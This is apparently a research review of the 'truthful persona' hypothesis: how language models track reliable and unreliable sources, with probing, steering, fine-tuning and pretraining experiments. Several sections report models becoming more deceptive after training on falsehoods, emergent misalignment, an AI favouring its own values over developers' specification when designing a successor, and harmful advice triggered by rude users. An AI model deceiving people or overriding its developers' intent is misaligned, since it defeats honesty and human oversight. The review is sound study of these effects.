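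The experimenter should derive the direction from sources that never covered the held-out subject. Otherwise, pushing along it may just make the model treat a dishonest source as a particular truthful source whose answers on that subject it has memorised. Random directions of the same length show how much any disturbance changes the answers, and a direction from the shuffled corpus shows how much of the change comes from source tags in general.

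Results for pretrained models are mixed. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on 1,024 factual questions. On average, directions specific to one domain raised the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be readable without influencing the output, which would weaken the claim that a persona controls what the model writes. However, both effects are small, and the general direction also reflected the model's tendency to please users, which may be irrelevant to factual questions.

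*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a direction for correctness influenced Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers to 617 TruthfulQA questions. Random directions changed the error rate by only 0.8 percentage points. A direction that works within one benchmark may be specific to it, so this result doesn't contradict Ying and colleagues.

Deleting the probe's direction instead of adding it can easily give misleading results. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tried this on networks that had learned simple tasks, such as keeping track of whether a count is odd or even. A new probe trained after the deletion was as accurate as before (0.988 against 0.987 in one network), because other directions carried the same information. A lack of effect on the network's behavior therefore didn't show that it ignored that information. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance.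 The accuracy of two pretrained models fell by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting equally many random directions lowered it by less than 3%. A persona experiment needs both a new probe trained after the deletion and a comparison with a random deletion of the same size.

### Failures to look for

- The model hasn't learned the corpus. It also gives the wrong answers for sources and subjects it saw together in training.
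- It has memorised pairs. Its answers on those are right, but the gap on held-out subjects changes sign from run to run.
- It follows frequency or the easier rule. The correct share moves away from 50% by the same amount for good and bad sources.
- The wording reveals the group. The gap survives line-by-line shuffling of the tags, and the probe fails where the wording is misleading.
- The probe has memorised the sources. It learns random labels equally well and drops to chance on new sources.
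- The probe reads the source's usual answer instead of the true one. Its AUC for dishonest sources is far below 0.5.
- The best layer was a lucky find. The same search with shuffled labels produces a similar score.
- The intervention merely disrupts the model. Random directions have a similar effect, or unrelated answers get worse too.

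## Checking the prediction in models trained on real text

Before building their arithmetic corpus, Joshi and colleagues looked for signs of a truthful persona in a model trained on ordinary web text. Nobody had designed that model's training data, so frequency, style or something simpler could also explain its behaviour.

### Alpaca and TruthfulQA

The model was Alpaca, an early instruction-following version of LLaMA. The questions came from *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of common misconceptions that Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced in 2021. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. The best model they tested was truthful on 58%, compared with 94% for humans.

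Joshi and colleagues first tested whether they could predict if Alpaca's answer to a question would be truthful before it wrote anything. They trained linear probes on Alpaca's activations at the question, using truthfulness labels from GPT-judge, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether answers are truthful. Over 20 random splits of the questions, probes on the best layer reached a weighted F1 of about 65%.

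The probe's score is better than chance, but not by much. Alpaca was truthful on about 39% of the questions in a later test, and at that rate, random guesses in the right proportions would have a weighted F1 of about 52%. The probe's best accuracy was about 70%, compared with about 61% for always predicting an untruthful answer. Still, the probe seems to detect something in the question, because its score rose as Alpaca processed more of the question and was at chance on the instruction that all the prompts shared. A probe on the finished answer did only slightly better than the probe on the question.

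This result could arise without a persona. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe picks up the question's style or its false presuppositions. A question about why lightning never strikes twice probably appears on the web mostly next to answers that accept the myth, so a model that gave the most common continuation would also answer it falsely. Differences in Alpaca's knowledge between topics could contribute too. The probe did better on economics than on stereotypes, but it beat random guessing in five of the six largest categories, so topic can't be the whole explanation.

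In the second experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the questions, paired with either true or false answers, and tested it on the other 164. For comparison, they fine-tuned Alpaca on the same number of questions from TriviaQA (a trivia dataset) or MS MARCO (questions typed into a search engine). They also tested all the models on 83 questions about other misconceptions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

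| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

(The figures are shares of truthful answers, with 95% margins of error of up to 7.5 points for TruthfulQA and about 10 for BIG-bench.)

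The frequency of claims in the training data doesn't easily explain this result. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality gives a model no information about whether one day's weather reflects the climate, and a few hundred answers hardly change how common each claim is. Fine-tuning must have changed something that Alpaca uses for many subjects. Joshi and colleagues think it made Alpaca answer every question in the truthful persona.

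A simpler possibility is that Alpaca learned to contradict the question. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain false presuppositions, and that "no" is often the right answer. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that in a two-choice version of the benchmark, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A classifier that uses only six surface features, such as negation, hedging and length, identifies the true answers with 68.9% accuracy without access to the question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on an older multiple-choice version with the question hidden.

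Models trained on this benchmark do learn the patterns. *Judging by the Cover* also includes a test set in which the false answers have the features typical of true ones. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA was right only 26.7% of the time on this set, far below the 50% expected by chance. Training it on a cleaned version of TruthfulQA raised this to 45.0%. Unlike these classifiers, Alpaca had to write its own answers, but its fine-tuning data came from the same benchmark and probably contained much the same patterns.

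The TriviaQA and MS MARCO controls show that practice at answering questions isn't enough, but they don't rule out that the model learned to say "no". Trivia answers are mostly names, so training on them wouldn't teach a model to say "no". A better control would be true answers to ordinary questions where "no" is usually correct.

Joshi and colleagues give two replies to the objection. The first is that Alpaca also improved on categories they left out of fine-tuning, almost as much as when it trained on all of them. The improvement therefore can't come only from lessons specific to one subject, but a habit of contradicting the question would carry over to new categories just as well.

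The BIG-bench result is the better reply because its questions come from a different dataset, but it supports only half of the claim. Training Alpaca on true answers raised its score by 5 points, or about four questions out of 83. That is well within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that the model became more truthful outside TruthfulQA. Training on false answers lowered the score by more than 23 points, which is fairly good evidence that the model became less truthful, though it could instead have learned to agree with whatever misconception a question suggests.

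Alpaca also needed few examples to learn. Fine-tuning on 20% of the questions worked as well as fine-tuning on 80%, and putting 20 examples in the prompt produced a substantial gain without any fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues would expect this if the persona already existed and only had to be selected. But a model can also learn a habit of saying "no" from few examples, and that might explain the results too.

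Explaining the fine-tuning results requires a feature that many subjects share, but that feature could be scepticism towards the question rather than truthfulness. Questions about surprising truths would show which it is, because a model that had only learned to be sceptical would get worse at answering them.

Repeating the experiment on today's chatbots would probably tell us less, because developers now train models specifically to be truthful. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that the most capable models now often get the best scores, whereas in 2021 large models like GPT-3 did worse because they were better at imitating human errors. This reversal seems to extend to models with only pretraining, but those still score well below chatbots of similar general ability. Further training may work by selecting a truthful persona or just by rewarding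 true answers directly, and the scores don't show which.

### False sentences before a true one

The calculation in the first section predicts that a false statement should make a model expect more falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with sentences about which language a person speaks. The model completed a sentence after reading either true or false sentences of the same kind. Each comparison used 128 sets of sentences.

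The correct answer was about 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. For example, if Llama assigned the right language a probability of 80% after two true sentences, it would assign it about 18% after two false ones.

They then tried to reverse the effect by changing the activations. They computed the average difference between activations for true and false sentences at layer 11, multiplied it by three, and added it to all the activations in that layer. The correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences.

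We would expect this if Llama inferred from the context that the source was unreliable, but another explanation assumes less. Language models are good at continuing patterns, and two sentences that pair people with the wrong languages form one. A model could learn from them that the usual answers don't apply to *this kind of sentence*, without inferring anything about the writer. Only the persona explanation clearly predicts a similar drop after false sentences on an unrelated subject, and Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test for that.

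The steering result has a similar limitation. It suggests that the direction affects Llama's answers, but the direction came from the same kind of sentences used in the test. Steering might only increase the probability Llama gives to what it has memorized about people's languages.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tracked a similar effect over the training of Pythia-6.9B, using prompts of four statements. They compared the model's uncertainty about the last statement when the earlier ones were false and when they were true, and trained a probe to tell the two contexts apart.

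| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false statements (entropy) | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.759 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

In Ravfogel and colleagues' small network, the distinction between true and false appeared abruptly, long after the network had memorised the facts. Here, the distinction developed while the model was still learning facts, although the effect of false statements kept growing after it had learned most of them. Ravfogel and colleagues suspect that the phases overlap because a model trained on web text continually encounters new facts. A model that was getting better at continuing patterns could show a similar trend, so the table isn't evidence for the persona explanation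 over the modest one.

### Neighbouring checkpoints can disagree

The rise in Pythia wasn't entirely smooth. The probe's AUC fell from 0.835 to 0.783 between steps 120,000 and 130,000, then recovered to 0.831 by the end. Other models show much larger swings. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) of the open models OLMo3 and Apertus. On a simple arithmetic test, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The answers to the prompt's examples were 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the middle checkpoint continued that sequence instead of doing the sums.

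One of their tests separates what is true from what sounds true. The prompt labels claims that are obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then judges claims whose plausibility is misleading, such as common misconceptions or the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. OLMo3 checkpoints switched back and forth between labelling these claims by truth and by plausibility.

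The examples in the prompt fit both rules, truth and plausibility, so a checkpoint that follows plausibility is still consistent with them. It may also represent the truth but rely on it less. This matters for the persona hypothesis because a model that grouped sources by how plausible they sound would pass many tests of truthfulness. Whether it passed a stricter test could depend on the point in training at which the experimenter saved it.

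A second test uses "persona" more narrowly, to mean one historical figure rather than a group of sources. Wen and colleagues put 90 to 102 biographical facts about a figure into the prompt, each too general to identify anyone on its own, then asked for the figure's name and for further facts, such as the name of his doctor. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B identified Hitler about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the further facts swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Each figure had only five test questions, so changed answers to a few of them could explain swings this large. Even so, the result shows that a model can reliably identify a speaker without reliably answering as that speaker would.

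Wen and colleagues excluded several dull explanations:

- The same checkpoints gave stable results on ten ordinary datasets, so the models weren't fluctuating in general.
- The swings remained when the researchers compared probabilities instead of counting correct answers.
- One more training step barely changed a checkpoint's answers, even with a high learning rate.
- Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints made the swings smaller but didn't remove them.

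They suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one the model uses. In a small experiment on the arithmetic test, they could stabilise a model's behaviour in either direction by choosing the data. Such competition would explain the swings without personas, but it is also compatible with the model having learned a truthful persona that it doesn't always use.

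For the persona hypothesis, the practical consequence is that one checkpoint is weak evidence in either direction. The experiments on Alpaca and Llama 3 each tested one finished model. A different stopping point might have given a stronger result or none. Testing several checkpoints helps, but so does testing several datasets, since a checkpoint that generalised well on one dataset often did poorly on another. (The agreement between datasets was higher in larger models.)

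Wen and colleagues also flipped the labels in prompts about film reviews, so that "positive" meant "negative". Larger models often followed the flipped labels. This supports the modest explanation of the Llama 3 result, because a model can adopt a false pattern from the prompt even when nothing suggests a dishonest writer.

### Named sources in a prompt

The persona hypothesis is about how a model continues a source's text. A related question is whether a model that reads conflicting claims from named sources relies more on the reliable sources.

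In *Whose Facts Win?*, researchers gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality. The researchers attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. All the models preferred a table with a named source to one without.

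Because the sources were invented, the models can't have memorised their track records. They must have generalised from what they had learned about newspapers or agencies in general, which resembles the grouping that the persona hypothesis describes. But the models may not have formed this grouping by tracking which sources were accurate. Web text contains many explicit statements that official sources are trustworthy, and these models had also been trained further on how to respond to users. A model could have learned this ranking as a fact about the world, just as it could learn a ranking of cities by population.

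The ranking was also easy to overturn. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all the models switched from the government's answer to the user's, even though the second copy added no evidence. Attributing the two copies to different users had a similar effect. But when both users' names appeared above a single table, the models still preferred the government's answer. They were evidently responding to the repeated text, not to the number of sources that agreed.

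The researchers also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference was for the same source their answers had favored, but stronger. In 38, it was for the other source, mostly where a model's answers had already been unusual.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a wider gap between recognising a good source and using it. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to 4chan, and labelled each document with a web address. The prompts told the models being tested to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often five models failed to ignore 4chan.

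| Model | Repeated 4chan when it was the only source with an answer | Failed to give Britannica's answer when 4chan contradicted it | Used 4chan's information in a summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

When asked, all the models could correctly state which sources were better. Most could also act on this when a better source was available (middle column). The models mainly had trouble ignoring a bad source when nothing contradicted it. In one case, Gemini noted in its reasoning that fan fiction isn't a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

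These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The three models that reason before answering (Gemini, o4-mini and o3) did much better on contradictions, but size within a model family made little difference, with Gemma 3 27B barely better than the 4B version. The models also had more trouble using the difference between sources in real news articles, where reliable and unreliable sources write in a similar style. On contradictions between Reuters and unreliable websites, Gemini's error rate was 24.0%, compared with an average of 9.3% for the synthetic documents. In many of these errors, Gemini abstained, sometimes while correctly explaining that Reuters was more trustworthy.

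Ahdritz and Kleiman argue that such failures are unsurprising, because pretraining mixes documents without labels and leaves models to distinguish sources mainly by superficial style, which is close to the style explanation. The results count against a stronger version of the persona hypothesis, in which the assistant itself answers as a member of the truthful persona, because a careful newspaper would not report an agency's budget on the authority of a single 4chan post. They don't refute the hypothesis itself, since a model could correctly infer that 4chan is unreliable and still copy an answer from it because the user asked for one.

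### Does training on falsehoods spread?

If models group dishonest sources together, fine-tuning a model on one kind of falsehood should make it more dishonest elsewhere. Testing this means running the Alpaca experiment with false answers on a larger scale. The prediction is also related to emergent misalignment, the finding that narrow fine-tuning, such as on insecure code, can lead to harmful behaviour on unrelated questions.

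In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice. They compared each model with one fine-tuned on correct answers in the same field. On part of the MASK benchmark, which tests whether models contradict their own answers under pressure, the honesty score was 55.1 after correct medical training and 38.0 after incorrect training. For mathematics, the scores were 56.9 and 34.3.

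On a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, the share of deceptive responses rose from 22.2% after correct medical advice to 34.5% after severely wrong advice. Not every comparison went this way. Subtly wrong mathematics made almost no difference (24.3% against 24.0%), and severely insecure code had less effect than subtly insecure code. On the part of MASK about disinformation, wrong mathematics reduced dishonesty.

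Hu and colleagues also mixed small amounts of wrong medical advice into ordinary instruction data. When 1% of the data was wrong advice, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score on MASK fell by about 25% relative to the original model, while Llama's fell by 8%. On DeceptionBench, Llama was less deceptive with 5% bad data than with none (21.1% against 25.7%), and there was no steady trend as the proportion grew.

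The comparison with correct answers makes these results hard to attribute to fine-tuning in general, and frequency can't explain why bad medical advice would affect lies about a product. A group of unreliable or malicious speakers is a natural explanation, but the group doesn't have to be defined by falsehood. Wrong medical advice and insecure code are both harmful, so the model may have learned to answer like someone who doesn't care about harm. Wen and colleagues also found that the same fine-tuning on insecure code made some OLMo3 checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, which is another reason for caution.

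Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied what such training changes inside the model. They had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures and used truth probes to compare false claims that each figure would have accepted with false claims that the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth.

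Ordinary fine-tuning on a character made the model assert the character's errors, but barely changed how true the probes rated them. When a user objected, the model playing Darwin largely withdrew its claim about the aether. In models with emergent misalignment, however, the probes rated false claims about historical atrocities as considerably more true than before, and the models defended misaligned claims about half the time. More intensive character training had effects between these two.

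The direction that separated claims the character would accept from claims it would reject was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. This suggests that a model can represent what a speaker would say separately from what is true. The persona hypothesis requires this separation if a model is to imitate a dishonest source without losing the right answer. However, the result depends on the probes, which Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge may respond to plausibility rather than truth.

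Another experiment used falsehoods that aren't obviously harmful. Researchers asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer the gender of 400 bloggers from their writing, explain its reasoning and commit to an answer. It was wrong 29% of the time. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on either its correct or incorrect responses. In another version, they reversed the final answer in the 284 correct responses but left the reasoning unchanged.

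To test whether training on false answers led to other dishonesty, the researchers used 90 questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, along with tests of sycophancy, false premises and lying under pressure. On the censorship questions, most of the fine-tuned models followed the official line about 14 percentage points less often than the original model. Whether they had trained on true or false answers made no difference to this or to how often they deflected the question, and the result held for Gemma 3 27B too. Without the comparison with true answers, training on falsehoods would have appeared to make a model more honest.

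The persona hypothesis doesn't clearly predict that training on the model's own mistakes would affect its answers elsewhere. Qwen had produced those mistakes itself, so it may not have represented them as false, and honest people also misjudge a blogger's gender. The reversed answers are harder for the hypothesis to explain, because each contradicts the reasoning before it. If Qwen had associated them with a dishonest source, training on them would probably have had some effect elsewhere. Qwen may instead have learned a narrow rule about the last line.

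The researchers therefore also selected 34 persuasive but false responses, for posts where a probe could recover the blogger's true gender 74% of the time. Training on these made the model follow the official Chinese line somewhat more but had no effect on lying under pressure. This is a weak test of what happens when a model learns to state things it represents as false, because there were so few examples and the probe failed to recover the correct answer in about a quarter of cases. Prompting the model to play a deceiver also had no consistent effect.

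Wrong medical advice may spread further because it is easier to recognise as wrong, because it is harmful, or because Hu and colleagues used more of it. Training one model on equal amounts of harmless and harmful falsehoods, all of which it can demonstrably recognise as false, would show whether falsehood alone is enough to cause the spread.

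## How far synthetic corpora resemble real training data

Artificial corpora are useful because they leave out most of what real text contains, but experiments on them can give misleading results if something they omit matters. Some simplifications make a truthful persona easier to learn than it would be from web text, while others remove cues that might help a model trained on real text.

### Who writes the text

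In the arithmetic corpus, the first token of each line names the source. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on real text would have to infer the source from the text itself, though they cite evidence that language models can infer properties of characters that a text doesn't state. The tag weakens the evidence that models infer a persona *from context*, since the network was given the source's name. An experimenter could test this claim by replacing the tags with weaker clues. For example, each source could have its own mix of optional wordings, such as "equals" or "makes", and use its preferred ones only 70% of the time. Making the mixes more alike would show how much evidence about the source a network needs before it applies the source's record of truthfulness. The mixes would have to be unrelated to truthfulness, or the experiment would test the style explanation instead.

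Joshi and colleagues also concede that their truthful sources agree on almost everything, while real ones don't. A medical journal may be careless about economics. It is therefore doubtful that tracking a source's general reliability helps a model much in predicting real text. Suppose half of all sources belong to a mostly reliable camp and half to a mostly unreliable one. Each source follows its camp on only some subjects, chosen at random, and does the opposite on the rest. As before, a source is right 90% of the time on subjects where it is truthful and 10% of the time where it is dishonest. The table shows how well one right answer predicts the same source's next answer on a different subject.

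| Subjects on which a source follows its camp | Chance that the next answer is right | Saving in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.82 | 0.32 bits |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.12 bits |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.04 bits |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.008 bits |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.0005 bits |

If sources follow their camp on 80% of subjects, the saving is only about an eighth of what it is in a fully clustered corpus. It shrinks this much because inconsistency weakens both steps of the inference, from the first answer to the camp and from the camp to the next answer. A long document gives more evidence of the camp than a single answer does, so a real model could save more. Training networks on several corpora between the clustered and crossed extremes would show how consistent sources must be for the carry-over to occur.

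Joshi and colleagues don't discuss the small number of sources, which may have let the network match source G to one or two others without forming anything like a general group. Real corpora contain vast numbers of sources, most of which contribute little text. This makes grouping more useful, because a model can't learn every source's habits separately, but also harder, because there is less evidence about each source. One could keep a corpus at 280,000 lines and raise the number of sources from 7 to 7,000, which would cut each source's share from 40,000 lines to 40. If the network still carried records over to held-out subjects, that would be much better evidence for a persona than a match between two or three sources.

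### What the sources write

Joshi and colleagues made true and false answers about equally hard to compute, but they acknowledge that one or the other might be simpler in real text. Their experiment therefore can't show what happens when ease of prediction and the persona favor different answers. A real model might give the right answer even when imitating an unreliable source, because it has learned the right answer better. An experimenter could add steps to the false rule for the held-out operator and find the point at which the network stops giving a dishonest source's answer. It would also be worth making the false rule easier than the true one, since many popular misconceptions are simpler than the truth.

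The false answers themselves are unrealistic too. Ravfogel and colleagues draw them uniformly from the whole list of attributes, and they concede that real falsehoods have a distribution of their own. People who get Australia's capital wrong mostly say Sydney, not Lima. This threatens their account of how a network detects a false statement, which relies on the network expecting the true attribute. If 70% of the statements about a subject are false and half of those repeat the same misconception, the misconception accounts for 35% of the statements and the truth for 30%. The network would then presumably expect the misconception. Corpora in which some errors are shared and the rest are scattered could show how popular a misconception has to be before the network represents it as true. (Corpora with a single coherent false rule cover only the far end of this range.)

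Facts in these corpora also have no logical links. Ravfogel and colleagues give examples of what is missing:

- If A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C.
- Nobody is both alive and dead.
- Only certain kinds of place can have a capital.

The difference between synthetic and real text matters most for a negative conclusion. By the relabelling argument, nothing in a symmetric corpus identifies the truthful group, but links between facts might do so in real text. A synthetic corpus could test this. Two equally large camps would disagree about which region each town belongs to, and the dishonest camp's map would be false but consistent. Both camps would also print the same correct travel times between towns, which fit only the true map. If adding the travel times made the network favour the true map, then agreement with undisputed facts could identify the truthful camp without a majority. A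 small network might well fail to learn the connection, so a null result would be only weak evidence against this possibility.

Much misleading text contains no false statements, and none of the generators can produce such text. A company that reports its drug's five successful trials and omits the five failures would count as truthful in the grid of sources and subjects. A model could therefore learn a "truthful persona" that includes both this company and an impartial regulator, which limits what the experiments imply about honesty. To study omission, a generator could give every drug ten trial results and have one group of sources report all of them and another report only the favourable ones. Researchers could then test whether the model expects suspiciously good results from a selective source on a subject it has never seen that source cover.

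Intent is harder to add to a synthetic corpus, because a liar's text differs from an honestly mistaken source's only where the liar has a reason to write the truth. A corpus might include each source's public statements and private diary. The mistaken source would make the same error in both, while the liar would write the truth in the diary. If a model represents lying differently from error, it should predict that the liar's public statement on a held-out subject will be false and the diary entry true.

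### Small networks and repeated text

The networks are tiny by current standards and are trained on the same corpora many times over. Joshi and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Ravfogel and colleagues call their one-layer network a proof of concept and say it shows one way a truth direction can arise, probably not the only one.

The effect of model size is hard to predict. A large model has more room to memorise which source is right about what, which would weaken the case for personas, but it may also form general categories that a small one can't. Repetition in the training data also favours memorisation, so training models of several sizes on the same kind of corpus, with each line appearing only once, would separate the effect of size from that of repetition.

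### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

Results from synthetic corpora matter for real models only if real text has a similar structure. In particular, one false statement should make another nearby more likely. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this pattern in MAVEN-Fact (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 112,276 events in 4,480 documents, with each event labeled by whether the text presents it as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or something less definite. They used the 2,913 articles in its training portion and kept the 71,274 events labeled as certain either way.

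Of these events, 2.09% were "certain-false". If they were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. The share of certain-false events also varied 23% more between articles than chance would predict. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that false assertions tend to cluster within articles, and that a model can therefore reduce its loss by tracking truth.

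The clustering seems real, but it is weak. When one event in an article is labelled certain-false, the chance that another is too rises from about 2.1% to 4.3%. Knowing the first event's status would therefore reduce a model's uncertainty about the second's by roughly 0.0003 bits. In the toy corpus with 1% false examples, the reduction was 0.08 bits, nearly 300 times as much, because the generator always makes both facts in an example false together. A model could gain more by pooling evidence over a whole article. Still, it would gain far more from tracking truth in the toy corpus than in these articles, even if the labels had the meaning the argument requires.

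However, the labels don't show whether a text is accurate, because Li and colleagues asked annotators to judge each event from the text alone. In one of their examples, a report says that a driver braked but was "unable to stop" in time. The event "stop" counts as certain-false because the text says it didn't happen, even though the report may be completely accurate. Conversely, if an article described an invented massacre as fact, the massacre would count as certain-true.

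The analysis therefore measures how often articles say that something did *not* happen, not how often they are wrong. It shows that articles reporting one non-event tend to report others. One would expect this even from perfectly reliable articles, since an account of a failed coup will mention several things the plotters didn't manage to do. A model can predict such sentences without predicting that the author will make errors, so the doubling is compatible with a corpus in which every source is truthful.

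Part of the clustering may come from the labelling. Under one of the rules Li and colleagues gave annotators, if an event certainly didn't happen, its preconditions also count as certain-false. This creates pairs of certain-false events within an article, whoever wrote it. An article may also mention the same non-event several times. Ravfogel and colleagues don't report how much clustering remains without these pairs.

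The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is still plausible, since conspiracy sites are probably more likely than encyclopedias to follow one falsehood with another. But the MAVEN-Fact analysis gives it almost no support. A proper test would sample claims at random from many websites, check them against outside evidence, and measure whether a false claim about one subject predicts a false claim by the same source about a different subject. Even with corrected labels, this dataset couldn't provide that test, because events in a single article usually concern the same subject.

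### Adding documents to real pretraining text

Researchers can also add synthetic documents to real text instead of making an artificial corpus more realistic. The model then learns from ordinary language with its usual mixture of sources, while the researchers still control the documents they added.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used this design to study whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then about 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality text. For two of the versions, about 1% of the tokens came from synthetic documents, such as stories, news articles and research papers, about AIs facing a high-stakes decision. The AIs chose well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

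The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. They wrote none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks.

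| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 45% | 40% |
| Real text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Real text plus AIs that choose badly | 51% | 40% |
| Real text plus AIs that choose well | 9% | 6% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because those models had about the same number of synthetic documents on the same scenarios. The gap is large, and it also appears on the textbook questions, so the models hadn't just memorised what to do in particular scenarios. The fall from 45% to 9% is a little less dramatic than it sounds, because the original model had little overall preference to correct. The researchers presented the two actions in both orders, so a model that chose at random would score 50%.

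All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on good examples still did better, choosing the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on real text alone. The model trained on bad examples was now also less misaligned than the one trained on real text alone, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target. Each version was trained only once, so it's hard to know how much to read into this reversal.

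These results measure how often the models make misaligned choices, not how truthful they are, although some of the scenarios involve deception. The paper's factual benchmarks test whether the models retain factual knowledge. The experiment does suggest that a model can learn how a kind of character tends to behave and apply that to situations it hasn't seen the character face, which is part of what the persona hypothesis requires. But most of the documents are about AIs rather than written by them, so no source has a record of true or false statements.

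*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closer to adding a source. It inserts short first-person reflections into ordinary pretraining documents, relating each document to a list of principles (a "constitution"). Another language model wrote the reflections, which average 53 tokens. They appear in about 10% of the documents, made up of all those that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. A special token precedes each reflection, so the corpus contains one tagged source among many untagged ones.

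The researchers compared models trained with reflections from the start, with reflections only in the final stage of pretraining, with both, and with none. A further control excluded the harmful documents. The first two models were trained on the same tokens, which makes it easier than usual to isolate the effect of timing. All the models then had the same post-training, normally on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answers in the persona of the reflections.

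The models in the main experiment had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. On moral dilemmas that the reflections didn't target, the model with early reflections made risky choices about 18 percentage points less often than the model without reflections, and about 19 points less often than the model with late reflections. In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, these differences were only about 2 and 4 points. Someone who had run only the smaller experiment would probably have concluded that early reflections hardly affect such choices, which is a good reason to be cautious about negative results from much smaller networks.

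What lasted depended on the later training:

- The advantage on risky choices appeared only if the post-training conversations matched the persona of the reflections. Using the same special token made little difference.
- The researchers removed from post-training every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited such articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without reflections never did. It couldn't have, because it had never learned that the articles existed.
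- Another 60,000 training examples about chemistry weakened every model's values, but those with early reflections stayed ahead. Resistance to harmful requests collapsed in all of them, and mixing in 3,000 safety examples restored it.

This study didn't test factual truthfulness either. Its closest measure is a ranking of 16 values based on the models' choices in dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and has to decide whether to report them. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the larger models with early reflections, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the others. The ranking shows which values a model's choices favor, but not whether its statements are true, since a model can choose to report fraud in a dilemma and still repeat common misconceptions.

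The two studies found different effects of timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents near the end of pretraining, whereas reflections added late had no effect on risky choices in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues' documents closely resemble their test scenarios, while the reflections comment on arbitrary web pages, so the model has to generalise further to apply them to an AI's dilemmas. If so, a persona may need to be present from early in training to carry over to very different subjects.

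### Traits that pass between similar characters

Neither study shows what determines whose behaviour a model adopts. *Story Imprinting* (2026) addresses this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which human characters give advice and no AI appears. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After fine-tuning, the assistant gave such advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one.

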